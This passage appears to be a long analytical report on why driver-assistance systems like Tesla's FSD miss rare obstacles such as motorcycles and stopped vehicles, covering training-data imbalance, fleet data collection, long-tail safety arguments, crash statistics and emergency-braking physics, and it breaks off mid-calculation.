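On this evidence, a higher risk to motorcyclists is possible but unproven, and more cases alone may not settle the question. In July 2026, Tesla reported a record 236 crashes involving its driver assistance, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Public versions of these reports show whether the other party was a motorcycle, but Tesla withholds nearly every description of what happened as confidential business information, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Without those descriptions, a fallen motorcycle, a drunk driver and a failure to detect a rider can all look the same in the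 data, as they did in 2022.

Track tests need neither mileage nor Tesla's cooperation. For years, the American Motorcyclist Association has urged NHTSA to test whether new cars detect motorcycles, as European programmes do. NHTSA declined to tell McFarland why it had not done so. Another riders' group, the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, put automated driving on its 2026 legislative agenda, according to CycleFish's *NHTSA Launches New Tesla Investigation*. IIHS has since begun testing emergency braking with a motorcycle target.

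## How rare objects and scenes degrade a learned detector

Most driving detectors have a motorcycle category, but motorcycles make up a tiny share of the training data. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data sheet for the nuScenes collection of urban driving, lists 493,322 labels on cars and 12,617 on motorcycles. Detectors usually do worst on the objects and scenes that were rarest in training. This weakness probably contributed to some crashes of cars with Level 2 systems. In other crashes, the car's software had rules to ignore the obstacle or not to brake for it, so more training data alone would not have helped.

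### Why training favours common objects

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over all the labelled examples:

average loss = sum over categories of (share of examples × average loss in that category)

Cars account for 42.3% of nuScenes labels and motorcycles for 1.1%. If the network starts out equally bad at both, cutting its errors on cars by 1% lowers its average error as much as cutting its errors on motorcycles by 39%. Ambulances have only 49 labels, so eliminating every error on them lowers the average no more than cutting errors on cars by 0.01%.

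Frequency also affects confidence, because a network that minimises average error learns how common each category is as well as what it looks like. Suppose a blurred patch of an image is 20 times as likely to come from a motorcycle as from background clutter, but such clutter is 100 times as common as motorcycles. The odds that the patch is a motorcycle are

20 × (1 ÷ 100) = 0.2, a probability of 17%

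Equally strong evidence for a car, which is 39 times as common, gives odds of 7.8 and a probability of 89%. With a 50% threshold, the software reports the car and discards the motorcycle. This keeps the number of errors low, but the loss gives the same weight to a missed motorcyclist and a false detection.

A large network can eventually fit its rare examples too, because it can do so without getting worse at detecting cars. But it may simply memorise them. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, labelled twice a second, so a single vehicle can supply about 40 labels. The motorcycle labels could therefore come from little more than 300 motorcycles, and the ambulance labels from two ambulances, which would give the network little basis for recognising others.

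Driving involves many kinds of situations that are each rare but together common. Researchers call these the long tail. If a car encounters each of 10,000 such situations once per million miles, it will encounter one of them every 100 miles on average.

### Rare combinations

A combination of conditions can be far rarer than any one of them. The table starts with a million labelled objects and uses round, illustrative shares. The first three are close to those in nuScenes, where about 30% of bicycles and motorcycles have a rider and 12% of the data comes from night drives.

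| Condition | Share that meets it | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 1% | 10,000 |
| With a rider | 30% | 3,000 |
| At night | 10% | 300 |
| Ahead in the car's own lane | 10% | 30 |
| Near the edge of the lane | 50% | 15 |

At two labels a second, 15 labels amount to less than eight seconds of driving, and could all show the same rider.

Multiplying like this assumes that the conditions are independent. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, provide counts that allow a check. They sorted images from BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, by type of road and time of day. Their training portion contains 3,365 riders, of whom 8.4% were on highways and 20.9% appeared at night. Multiplication predicts

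3,365 × 0.084 × 0.209 ≈ 59

riders on highways at night, and the actual number was 58. The same scenes contained 41,870 cars, trucks and buses. The calculation works only with shares measured among riders. Highway scenes at night make up 10.7% of all the images, which would suggest 360 riders, six times too many. Even the 58 may include cyclists, since the label covers both.

A network doesn't need a training example of every object in every condition. It can learn the shape of a motorcycle by day and the appearance of dark roads from cars at night, and may then recognise a motorcycle in the dark. How well this works seems to depend on the category of object. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes. Average precision for cars was 0.77 to 0.84 in fog and snow and still 0.56 to 0.65 at night. For buses, which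 are much rarer in driving data, average precision was 0.66 in fog, 0.20 in rain and 0.07 at night. The bus figures may be noisy if the test images contain few buses, but the difference is very large.

Rarity also makes failures harder to measure. Becker and colleagues required at least 500 people in a test condition before relying on the result. Their highway scenes at night had 94 people, including 11 riders. *WorkIng* (2026), a new dataset of highway work zones, leaves buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of its night evaluation because too few are labeled. A detector with a good overall score at night may therefore not have been tested on motorcycles.

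### Accuracy by category

*nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives results by category for two early detectors, one using lidar and the other using cameras. The table lists their average precision beside the number of labels for each category.

| Category | Labels | Lidar detector | Camera detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 68.4% | 47.8% |
| Pedestrian | 220,194 | 59.7% | 37.0% |
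| Truck | 88,519 | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| Trailer | 24,860 | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| Construction vehicle | 14,671 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Motorcycle | 12,617 | 27.4% | 29.0% |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 1.1% | 24.5% |

Rarity explains only part of the difference in scores between classes. Both detectors did better on motorcycles than on trucks, even though trucks have seven times as many labels. Construction vehicles vary greatly in size and shape, so the network learns less from each example about how to recognize others. Many bicycles were parked away from the road and partly hidden. When the nuScenes team counted only bicycles on roads and sidewalks, the lidar detector's score for them rose from 1% to 30%.

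Detectors have improved a lot since then. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from the self-driving company Waabi, combined lidar and cameras and scored 88.9% for cars, 80.2% for motorcycles and 90.7% for adults. It scored only 29.8% for children, who have about a hundredth as many labels as adults. A system that labels a child as an adult loses points in the benchmark but can still brake, so this gap is less alarming than it looks. The benchmark also counts vehicles only within 50 m, which a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) covers in 1.7 seconds, so a high score does not show that a detector works at the range needed on a highway.

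Cars on sale show a similar pattern. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports a study of more than 160,000 crashes in 18 states. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, but crashes with motorcycles by only 41% and with medium or heavy trucks by only 38%.

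IIHS and Transport Canada also tested five models from 2021 and 2022 on a track at 31 to 44 mph. The cars warned the driver in about nine out of ten runs at a standard car target, fewer than eight out of ten at a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of trailer, and about seven out of ten at motorcycle targets. Small size can explain the result for motorcycles but not for the larger vehicles, which fill more of the image than a car and usually return more radar energy. A shortage of these vehicles in the training data could explain their result, but so could software tuned to the car-shaped target that IIHS had used in its ratings for years.

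### Accuracy by day and night

On nuScenes, the early lidar detector's average precision was 36% lower at night than on the full set of test scenes. For two camera detectors, it was 55% and 58% lower. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness can't directly explain its drop. The nuScenes paper notes that night scenes contain very few objects and are harder to annotate. If these problems lowered the camera detectors' scores by the same 36%, darkness itself lowered the remaining scores by roughly a third.

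Training only on night scenes removes the difference between training and testing, but it leaves very few examples of some categories. *See through the Dark* (2025) trained camera networks this way to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. It scored them on the overlap between predicted and true shapes, where 100 is a perfect match. One network scored 34.5 on cars and 0.0 on motorcycles. The paper's own method, which adapts to the lighting in each scene, scored 37.7 and 14.8. Better processing of dark images therefore recovered some motorcycles from the same data, but most of the gap between cars and motorcycles remained.

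Lowering the threshold at night, a simpler remedy, appears to help little. Becker and colleagues ran a small general-purpose detector on BDD100K and found that its behaviour changed far more between day and night than between clear and rainy or snowy days. Giving each condition its own threshold raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed objects against false detections, by at most 0.014, because no threshold could restore the information the detector had lost.

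### Flashing emergency lights

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flashing lights might have contributed to crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof, with the lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15 seconds. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame.

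The detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 90% with the lights off, but swung up and down with them on, falling below 40% in three of the detectors. In one pair of frames it dropped from 98% to 3%. Light scattered inside the lens, known as flare, caused this by changing the car's colours in the image. In a test with blue lights and a dashboard camera, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, which matched the flash rate measured by a light sensor. A car at 30 m/s travels 23 m in each cycle, so software that needs several confident detections in a row could lose valuable distance. Three standard tracking programs failed to smooth out the dips.

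The effect was strongest in the dark. The researchers filmed another car from 5 m away as night fell. With the lights on, one detector's lowest confidence dropped from 95% in bright daylight to 59% in darkness. This makes flashing lights a weak explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened at 8:40 in the morning.

Flare is an optical problem, but a network can be trained to cope with it. Suitable examples are rare in public data. According to the catalogue Dataset Ninja, nuImages, a dataset related to nuScenes, has only 33 labels for flashing emergency lights outside its test images. Feldman and colleagues therefore drew artificial lights onto about 27,500 night images from BDD100K and retrained three detectors. They also built a filter to remove flare. The table gives average confidence on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

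| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Retraining alone helped Faster R-CNN considerably but made SSD worse. The results with the filter may be too favourable, because the researchers trained it on images from the same YouTube collection. They also measured confidence without counting false alarms, so some of the gain could come from the detectors becoming more confident about everything.

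The study shows that flashing lights can disrupt common detectors, but not that they disrupted Tesla's. The researchers had no access to Tesla's software, the crash footage or the reports on the 16 crashes they cite. When they disclosed their findings, NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly when emergency lights were flashing.

### Remedies for rare examples

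Resampling shows the network rare objects more often during training. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that included resampling and won that year's nuScenes detection challenge. The method also pasted rare objects into other scenes, which can add a motorcycle without repeating the 20 cars that may be in its original scene. Its average precision was 52.8%, against 30.5% for the early lidar detector, but it also made other design changes, such as giving groups of similar categories their own output branches. *Structure Aware and Class Balanced 3D Object Detection on nuScenes Dataset* (2022) also groups categories this way and gives cars their own branch, so that they cannot dominate what the network learns about other categories.

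Loss reweighting makes errors on rare objects count for more without changing the data. In the earlier example, weighting motorcycles by 39 would raise the confidence for the blurred patch from 17% to 89%, but it would do the same for all clutter that looks like that patch. In this respect, reweighting works like a lower threshold for motorcycles and causes more false alarms. Yang and colleagues note that resampling and reweighting have had limited success, often with worse results on common categories, because neither adds new examples.

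Synthetic data can add examples of rare objects. *nuCarla* (2025) uses a driving simulator to produce about as many moving road users as nuScenes has, with a larger share of motorcycles and bicycles. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates matching camera and lidar data for rare objects and checks each object's appearance and shape before using it. This improved detection of rare categories on nuScenes and on a Lyft dataset. However, a network may learn features of the simulation that real roads lack. *WorkIng* suggests that rendered images also avoid some of the lighting problems that limit cameras on real roads, which a night detector most needs to learn to handle.

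Pretrained vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images paired with text, which include many ambulances and motorcycles that are not in driving datasets. Yang and colleagues used a model trained on more than 10 billion such pairs. Compared with the best earlier method, average precision rose from 20.0% to 27.6% for the rarest nuScenes categories, from 75.9% to 80.2% for motorcycles and from 8.8% to 29.8% for children. When they replaced the model with a detector trained on driving images, the score for the rarest categories was only 12.2%, so the outside data accounts for much of the gain. The system is too slow to run in a moving car, but the researchers suggest using it to label training data or training a smaller network to imitate it.

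In *SemLT3D*, Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach using only cameras. A vision-language model guided a smaller detector during training. Average precision across 18 categories rose from 27.0% to 29.6%, and the detector still processed 29 images a second on research hardware. With a larger image network, the gain was only about one percentage point. Both papers report improvements, but detectors still miss or mislabel many of the rarest objects.

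### Which crashes a gap in training data can explain

One test of whether training data mattered in a crash is whether the same car, following the same rules, would have braked if its developers had trained it on more examples of the obstacle. The table applies this test to the main types of crash.

| Crash | Best-supported technical cause | Role of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control ignores a stopped vehicle | Deliberate filtering | Indirect at most |
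| Fire truck at Culver City | Fusion rule: radar and camera had to agree | Plausible |
| Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia | Stated design limit: no reliable emergency braking at high speed in the dark | Plausible |
| Crossing trailer at Williston | Stated design limit: no braking for crossing traffic | Documented gap, uncertain effect |
| Roadwork post in Anhui | Stated design limit: AEB responded to only three categories | Small for AEB |
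| Overturned trucks | Not established | Plausible |
| Steel ramp hit by a car using FSD | Not established | Plausible |
| Motorcycle at Draper | Not established; the car braked late | Possible |

Deliberately programming cruise control to ignore anything that has never moved is the clearest example of a problem that more images of stopped cars would not fix. Stationary vehicles are also not rare in training data. In nuScenes, 66% of vehicles with a recorded state were parked and another 10% had stopped. But most of them were presumably beside city streets, so a stopped car in a dark highway lane could still be rare.

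If a fusion rule requires the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes, a gap in the camera software's training can keep the car from braking. In the Culver City crash, the camera software might have recognised the diagonal fire truck sooner if it had been trained on more than the backs of vehicles. But the radar also had to confirm the truck, and nobody has published which sensor was late.

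Design limits such as Ford's and Xiaomi's often exist because weak recognition would otherwise cause false alarms. Better training could eventually lead a carmaker to relax such a limit, but it would not have helped the car on the day of the crash if the limit was a rule in the software. It might have helped if the limit described what the sensors could achieve, as Ford's statement about emergency braking at night appears to do. The camera in Philadelphia registered no threat, perhaps because its training included too few night examples or because the image was too dark or coarse to contain the necessary detail.

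Investigators described the relevant training images for only one of these crashes, Williston. Even in that case, the gap in the training images does not fully explain the crash, because AEB could also respond to an obstacle that the camera had not classified.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the training data mattered in the cases of the overturned trucks, the steel ramp and the Draper motorcycle, because the manufacturers publish neither their training data nor the detector's frame-by-frame output before a crash. Outsiders can learn even less about the detectors from the motorcycle crashes at Boca Raton and Monroe, because both drivers were pressing the accelerator.

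Investigators could test whether a crash resulted from too few training examples by using the original camera images, the detector's output for each one and a count of similar examples in the training set. They could then retrain the detector with more such examples and run it again on the same images. If it recognised the obstacle early enough for the vehicle to stop, without raising more false alarms, a gap in the training data would be the likely cause. If it still failed, the fault would more likely lie in the sensors or the network's design.

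## Whether data from millions of cars removes the rare failures

A carmaker with millions of cars on the road can collect examples of events that test cars almost never encounter. If a detector fails because its training included too few such examples, the fleet can supply more. Tesla has made this argument for over a decade. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," Elon Musk told reporters in 2015, according to Fortune (2015). It is much harder to show that the added examples remove the failures, and the crash figures Tesla had published by late 2026 do not show that they do.

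### How the fleet collects examples

A car on the road does not retrain its own network. Tesla's engineers do that centrally, in a loop that the company described to investors in April 2019:

1. Engineers write a trigger, a rule that tells customers' cars what to look for. It might fire when the driver brakes hard although the software had planned to keep going.
2. When the trigger fires, the car saves a short video clip and uploads it.
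3. People or software label the clips.
4. Engineers retrain the network with the new clips included.
5. Customers' cars run the new network in shadow mode, in which it makes predictions but controls nothing. Engineers compare its output with what the driver did or what happened next, and its mistakes suggest new triggers.

Software can label some driving data automatically. For example, if the network predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, software can check three seconds later whether it did. Other data has to be labelled by people. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* describes how bicycles carried on cars caused trouble for the network. Tesla requested more scenes from its fleet with a bicycle on or near a car, and staff sorted them into real cyclists, bicycles on racks and neither.

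Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on neural networks, argued that the networks need the right data, not huge amounts of the same kind, according to a viewer's summary in *Tesla Live Stream*, a discussion thread started by kiddz. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports that Musk added that the network observes and learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off.

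By 2021, the dataset for a new version of Autopilot held a million 10-second videos with six billion labelled objects and had been through the shadow-mode loop seven times, the newsletter Dynamically Typed reports. A team of 1,000 people could not label the clips fast enough, according to Inverse, so Tesla wrote software to label them automatically. The software processed 10,000 clips in a week to help the cars manage without radar, a job that would have taken people several months, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021). Tesla used simulation for scenes too rare for even the fleet to capture, such as people chasing a dog.

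Tesla has since moved to end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into a driving path. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for approval of FSD in Europe, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. In July 2026 early builds of v15, the next major version, were running in Tesla's robotaxis, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026).

A network trained end to end can use the driver's own steering and braking as its labels, so nobody has to draw a box around an overturned truck for the network to learn to avoid it. But most driving is lane-following, so common examples still far outnumber rare ones. Engineers also find it harder to tell why such a network failed, because it need not produce a list of detected objects for them to check.

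### The arithmetic in favour

Suppose a certain event, such as a truck lying on its side across the lane, happens once in 10 million miles. A billion miles of driving then contains

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 examples

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to see one such truck in more than 800 years. Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day on FSD by late April 2026, Electrek reports, so together they would meet about three a day, or 100 different trucks in five weeks.

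Collecting data during manual driving helps even more. In the first ten months of 2025, North American drivers of Teslas with active safety features drove about 25 billion miles manually, 13 times the distance that Tesla recorded for FSD. They would have encountered about 2,500 overturned trucks over that distance.

No test fleet can match this, but the advantage shrinks as events get rarer. If something happens once in 10 billion miles, all FSD drivers together would encounter it only about once a year. In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of data for safe unsupervised driving. He had earlier suggested 6 billion. The fleet has since passed 10 billion, and FSD still requires supervision in customers' cars. There is no reason in the arithmetic to expect a turning point at either total.

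### Events the network does not notice

A trigger that searches for motorcycles at night finds only those the network already detects. If the network mistakes an unlit motorcycle for background, the trigger does not fire and engineers never receive the clip. So the collected examples are mostly the easier ones.

Triggers can also respond to signs that the software missed something, such as a driver braking or swerving for no apparent reason, or two networks giving different results for the same scene. A network that misses a truck at 150 m may also recognise it at 40 m, and labelling software can then mark the truck in the earlier images. This relabelling is probably the best answer to the objection, because a car gets close to most of the obstacles it passes.

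Each of these methods has gaps. Networks trained on the same clips tend to miss the same things, and a driver looking at a phone does not brake. If the network notices 50 of 100 events and drivers react to 40 of the other 50, Tesla can collect 90 examples. The remaining 10 are the most dangerous, because neither the network nor the driver noticed them. A crash usually reveals such an event, but Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, says he knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. Tesla also gets no data when a car narrowly passes an obstacle that neither the network nor the driver noticed.

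### Too many kinds of rare event

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving until something fails and then fixing it may never make a car acceptably safe. If there are enough kinds of rare event, each fix removes only a tiny part of the total risk.

The table illustrates this. In every row, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles, but the number of different kinds of surprise varies. The table is based on the very generous assumption that engineers can fix each kind for good after a single example.

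| Kinds of surprise | Each kind occurs once every | Surprises left after 1 billion miles | Surprises left after 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million miles | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 million | 100 billion miles | 99% | 90% |

In the first row, data from the fleet solves the problem. In the last row, engineers have fixed nearly 10,000 kinds of event after a billion miles, but the car is only 1% safer. Engineers cannot tell from early progress which row is closest to reality, because the common kinds of event disappear first in every row.

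There may well be a great many kinds of rare failure, because ordinary things combine in unusual ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go, but if a road worker is holding it up, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* calculates that if any six of 100 subsystems can interact to cause a new problem, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. That figure counts the same six in every possible order. Counting each group of six once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one at a time.

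Counting combinations overstates the difficulty if a network can generalise. A network that has learned from overturned trucks may also brake for an overturned bus. If each fix covered 100 related kinds, the million kinds in the last row would be equivalent to 10,000. Braking should benefit from this more than most driving tasks, because the right response to nearly any large solid object in the lane is to slow down, and an occupancy network can be trained to detect solid objects of any kind. But harmless things such as steam, shadows and drifting bags also come in many rare varieties, and the software must learn not to brake hard for them.

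Koopman also argues that retraining may not fix even a known problem. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried to help Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, teach its cars to stop for school buses. The attempt failed, although school buses are common. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, but he presents this as speculation.

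He thinks companies are easily a decade away from handling enough rare events to make the remaining risk acceptable, if that is possible at all. In the meantime, robotaxi companies have remote staff who help when a car is unsure. These staff may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, so they could not help with a stopped vehicle that comes into view three seconds before impact.

In a Level 2 car the human is already at the wheel, but rarer failures can make that person less watchful:

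crash rate = failure rate × chance that the driver does not step in

Suppose the software fails once every 10,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of failures. That gives one crash per million miles. If better training cuts failures to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver now misses 5% of them, there is one crash per 2 million miles, so a tenfold drop in failures only halves the crash rate.

### Details the sensors never recorded

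More training examples cannot add information to an image. At 125 m, debris 15 cm high is about two pixels tall in the earlier example image. If a steel plate and a patch of tar produce the same two pixels, a network cannot learn to tell them apart. It can only learn how often such smudges are solid. If only one in 1,000 is, the network will correctly output a probability of 0.1%, and the car will not brake.

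A network can sometimes find the missing information by combining images as the car approaches, or by learning that vehicles swerving ahead often mean something is in the road. It can also learn to slow down when visibility is poor, as careful drivers do. With enough labelled clips, it can estimate distance and speed from video, as Tesla's does without radar. CleanTechnica thought Tesla's examples showed better tracking than with radar, but Tesla chose those examples. In the dark, a camera-only system still lacks the radar echo from an unlit car. Fleet data can show engineers where the cameras are inadequate, but they then need a better sensor to fix the problem.

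### What scaling studies have found

Researchers can measure how quickly driving networks improve with more data and computing. The largest such study comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict where road users, including the car itself, would go over the next 11 seconds. The loss followed the curve

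loss = a × (computing used in training)^b + constant

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows. The constant is the error that remains however far the first term falls.

The team then let the networks drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve, again with a constant. This supports Tesla's argument, because networks trained on more data with more computing also drove better. The best networks for a given amount of computing were about 50 times smaller than language models and needed more data, which also supports the argument.

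A curve of this shape also means that each improvement takes more data than the last. If, for illustration, failures above the constant halved with every tenfold increase in data, going from 6 million to 6 billion miles would cut them to an eighth. The researchers caution that they did not test a wide enough range of computing power to establish a law for simulated driving.

The study provides little evidence about missed obstacles. Its networks received the positions, sizes and speeds of objects that Waymo's perception software had already found, along with maps and traffic lights, but no camera images. A truck that the software missed would not have been in the input. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this simplified input, the limited size of the dataset and the overlap between examples all contribute to the constant.

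They also cite a more relevant 2024 study, in which Zheng and colleagues trained end-to-end networks on 30,000 hours of driving. Performance again followed a power law, and raising the share of rare scenes improved it significantly. That fits Karpathy's view that the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

Waymo has also measured how much driving it takes to find rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.39 million miles of recent driving for situations such as debris, construction zones and emergency vehicles blocking the road. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. The rules relied mostly on labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software, so they could overlook what that software had missed, and reviewers could only discard scenes. Waymo partly filled this gap by using a language model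 to search for unusual objects and by adding some hand-picked scenes.

A share of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,000, and an average driver covers 3,000 miles in three months. These scenes are unusual, but thousands of times more common than the once-in-10-million-mile event in the example above.

The resulting dataset has 4,021 clips. To score a network, Xu and colleagues compare its planned path with three paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. Training on the rare clips raised a simple network's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and choosing among several planned paths raised it to 7.39. The gain from the rare clips was small, though only about 2,000 of them were available for training.

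Results from other teams suggest that extra data helps some designs more than others. Adding other driving datasets clearly improved planners built on language models but barely helped those built on diffusion models, which generate a path by gradually refining random noise. One language-model planner trained only on the Waymo clips scored 7.74, while another trained on those clips and two other datasets scored 7.56. Later work has tried to get more out of each clip. *HERMES* (2026), for example, adds its own descriptions of the rare situations to the same dataset.

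### How many miles it takes to show a failure has gone

A run without failures proves less than it seems to. If failures happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rate × n)

Setting this to 5% gives a rate of about 3 ÷ n, so after n miles with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below that.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car does at least as well, it would have to drive

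3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Ladkin (2025), in the discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers had tackled the same problem almost a quarter of a century earlier.

Tesla's customers drive 275 million miles on FSD in under ten days, so distance is not the obstacle for Tesla. But drivers supervise the software, so these miles test the two together. Software updates are also a problem because each one may invalidate earlier experience, as Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If Tesla updated the software weekly, each version would cover only about 200 million miles, even if every car ran it.

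For one rare type of crash, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. A billion miles would include 100 of the overturned trucks in the example. If the cars avoided all 100, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% per encounter. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 30 billion miles. Engineers can save time by testing a new network on recorded clips, but not on clips used to train it, because it may have memorised them.

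In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The 3 ÷ n rule puts the upper limit on the incident rate at one per 127,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average US driver has a major collision once in 660,000 miles. At that rate, a driver would have a 56% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" also left out some crashes. In a critical newsletter article, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in reports to NHTSA.

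Far more data support the second claim. In five European countries, cars on FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million, according to EVwire (2026). At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had between eight and nine, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Tesla described FSD as 8.5 times safer, which is the result if FSD is counted as having one collision instead of none. The 3 ÷ n rule supports a factor of at least 2.9. In a later count, also from EVwire, FSD cars had three collisions in 40.7 million miles, which lowered the claimed advantage to about five times.

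### What the published FSD figures leave out

Tesla's European application has the most detailed figures, though they come from North America. The table gives major collisions per million miles for January to October of each year. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar device deployed. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

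| Road | FSD, 2024 | FSD, 2025 | Manual, 2025 | FSD compared with manual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 1.039 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

FSD improved on city streets between 2024 and 2025, most clearly on urban collectors, the busier local roads. On highways, where many of the crashes into stopped vehicles happened, the rate rose 17% even though FSD mileage quadrupled. That rise could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise, so they neither confirm nor rule out a modest improvement.

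Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. Part of that difference came from the mix of roads, because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If the manual drivers had used the same mix as FSD, the difference would have been 49%.

Other differences remain within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, light, traffic or the difficulty of the situation, and that it does not establish cause. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be safer drivers than others and may use it for easier miles. If they take over in heavy rain, any crashes that follow count as manual-driving crashes.

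He also objects that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The difference matters less for the crashes described here, since most drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation braked in the last second or not at all. Tesla also does not report deaths separately, which is a more serious gap.

Tesla's comparison with the average driver is weaker still. In July 2026 it reported one major collision per 5.5 million miles on FSD. That is about eight times the distance it estimates for the average US driver, but only 2.5 times the 2.2 million miles for its own cars driven manually. The average US car is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Tesla bases its estimate for the average driver on crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed, including some in which no airbag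 deployed. It has no directly comparable national figures for highways, so it splits the average by road type using the ratio from its own manually driven cars. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) describes political pressure to justify such claims.

Critics can also misread the counts, because more crashes would show that FSD is getting less safe only if crashes grew faster than mileage. Motorhead reports that crashes with airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance rose to 950 in January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and concludes that FSD is getting less safe. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, which would worsen the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

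These totals can't show whether a particular rare failure has been eliminated. FSD had 142 major highway collisions in the 2025 data. If one in 20 involved a stopped vehicle, that would be about seven, and preventing them all would lower the highway rate by only 5%, far less than the uncertainty in the comparison with 2024. Tesla could show whether the failure remains by publishing its collisions by type, along with how often its cars met the same hazard and braked in time without the driver's help.

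## Physics and track tests of emergency braking at highway speed

The same automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that stops a car from 25 mph every time can fail completely at 60 mph. Stopping distance grows faster than speed, so the system has to start braking when the obstacle is much farther away. It may also have to brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. Track tests have moved to higher speeds since 2022, but the tests for the main US ratings still go no higher than 43 mph.

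### Stopping distance and detection range

A car's stopping distance has two parts:

stopping distance = v × delay + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes take hold, and the second is the distance covered while braking. Doubling the speed doubles the first and quadruples the second.

Hard braking on dry asphalt reaches about 0.9 g, or 8.8 m/s². Allow a delay of 0.5 seconds, made up of 0.3 seconds for the software to decide and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force. From 62 mph (27.8 m/s), the car needs

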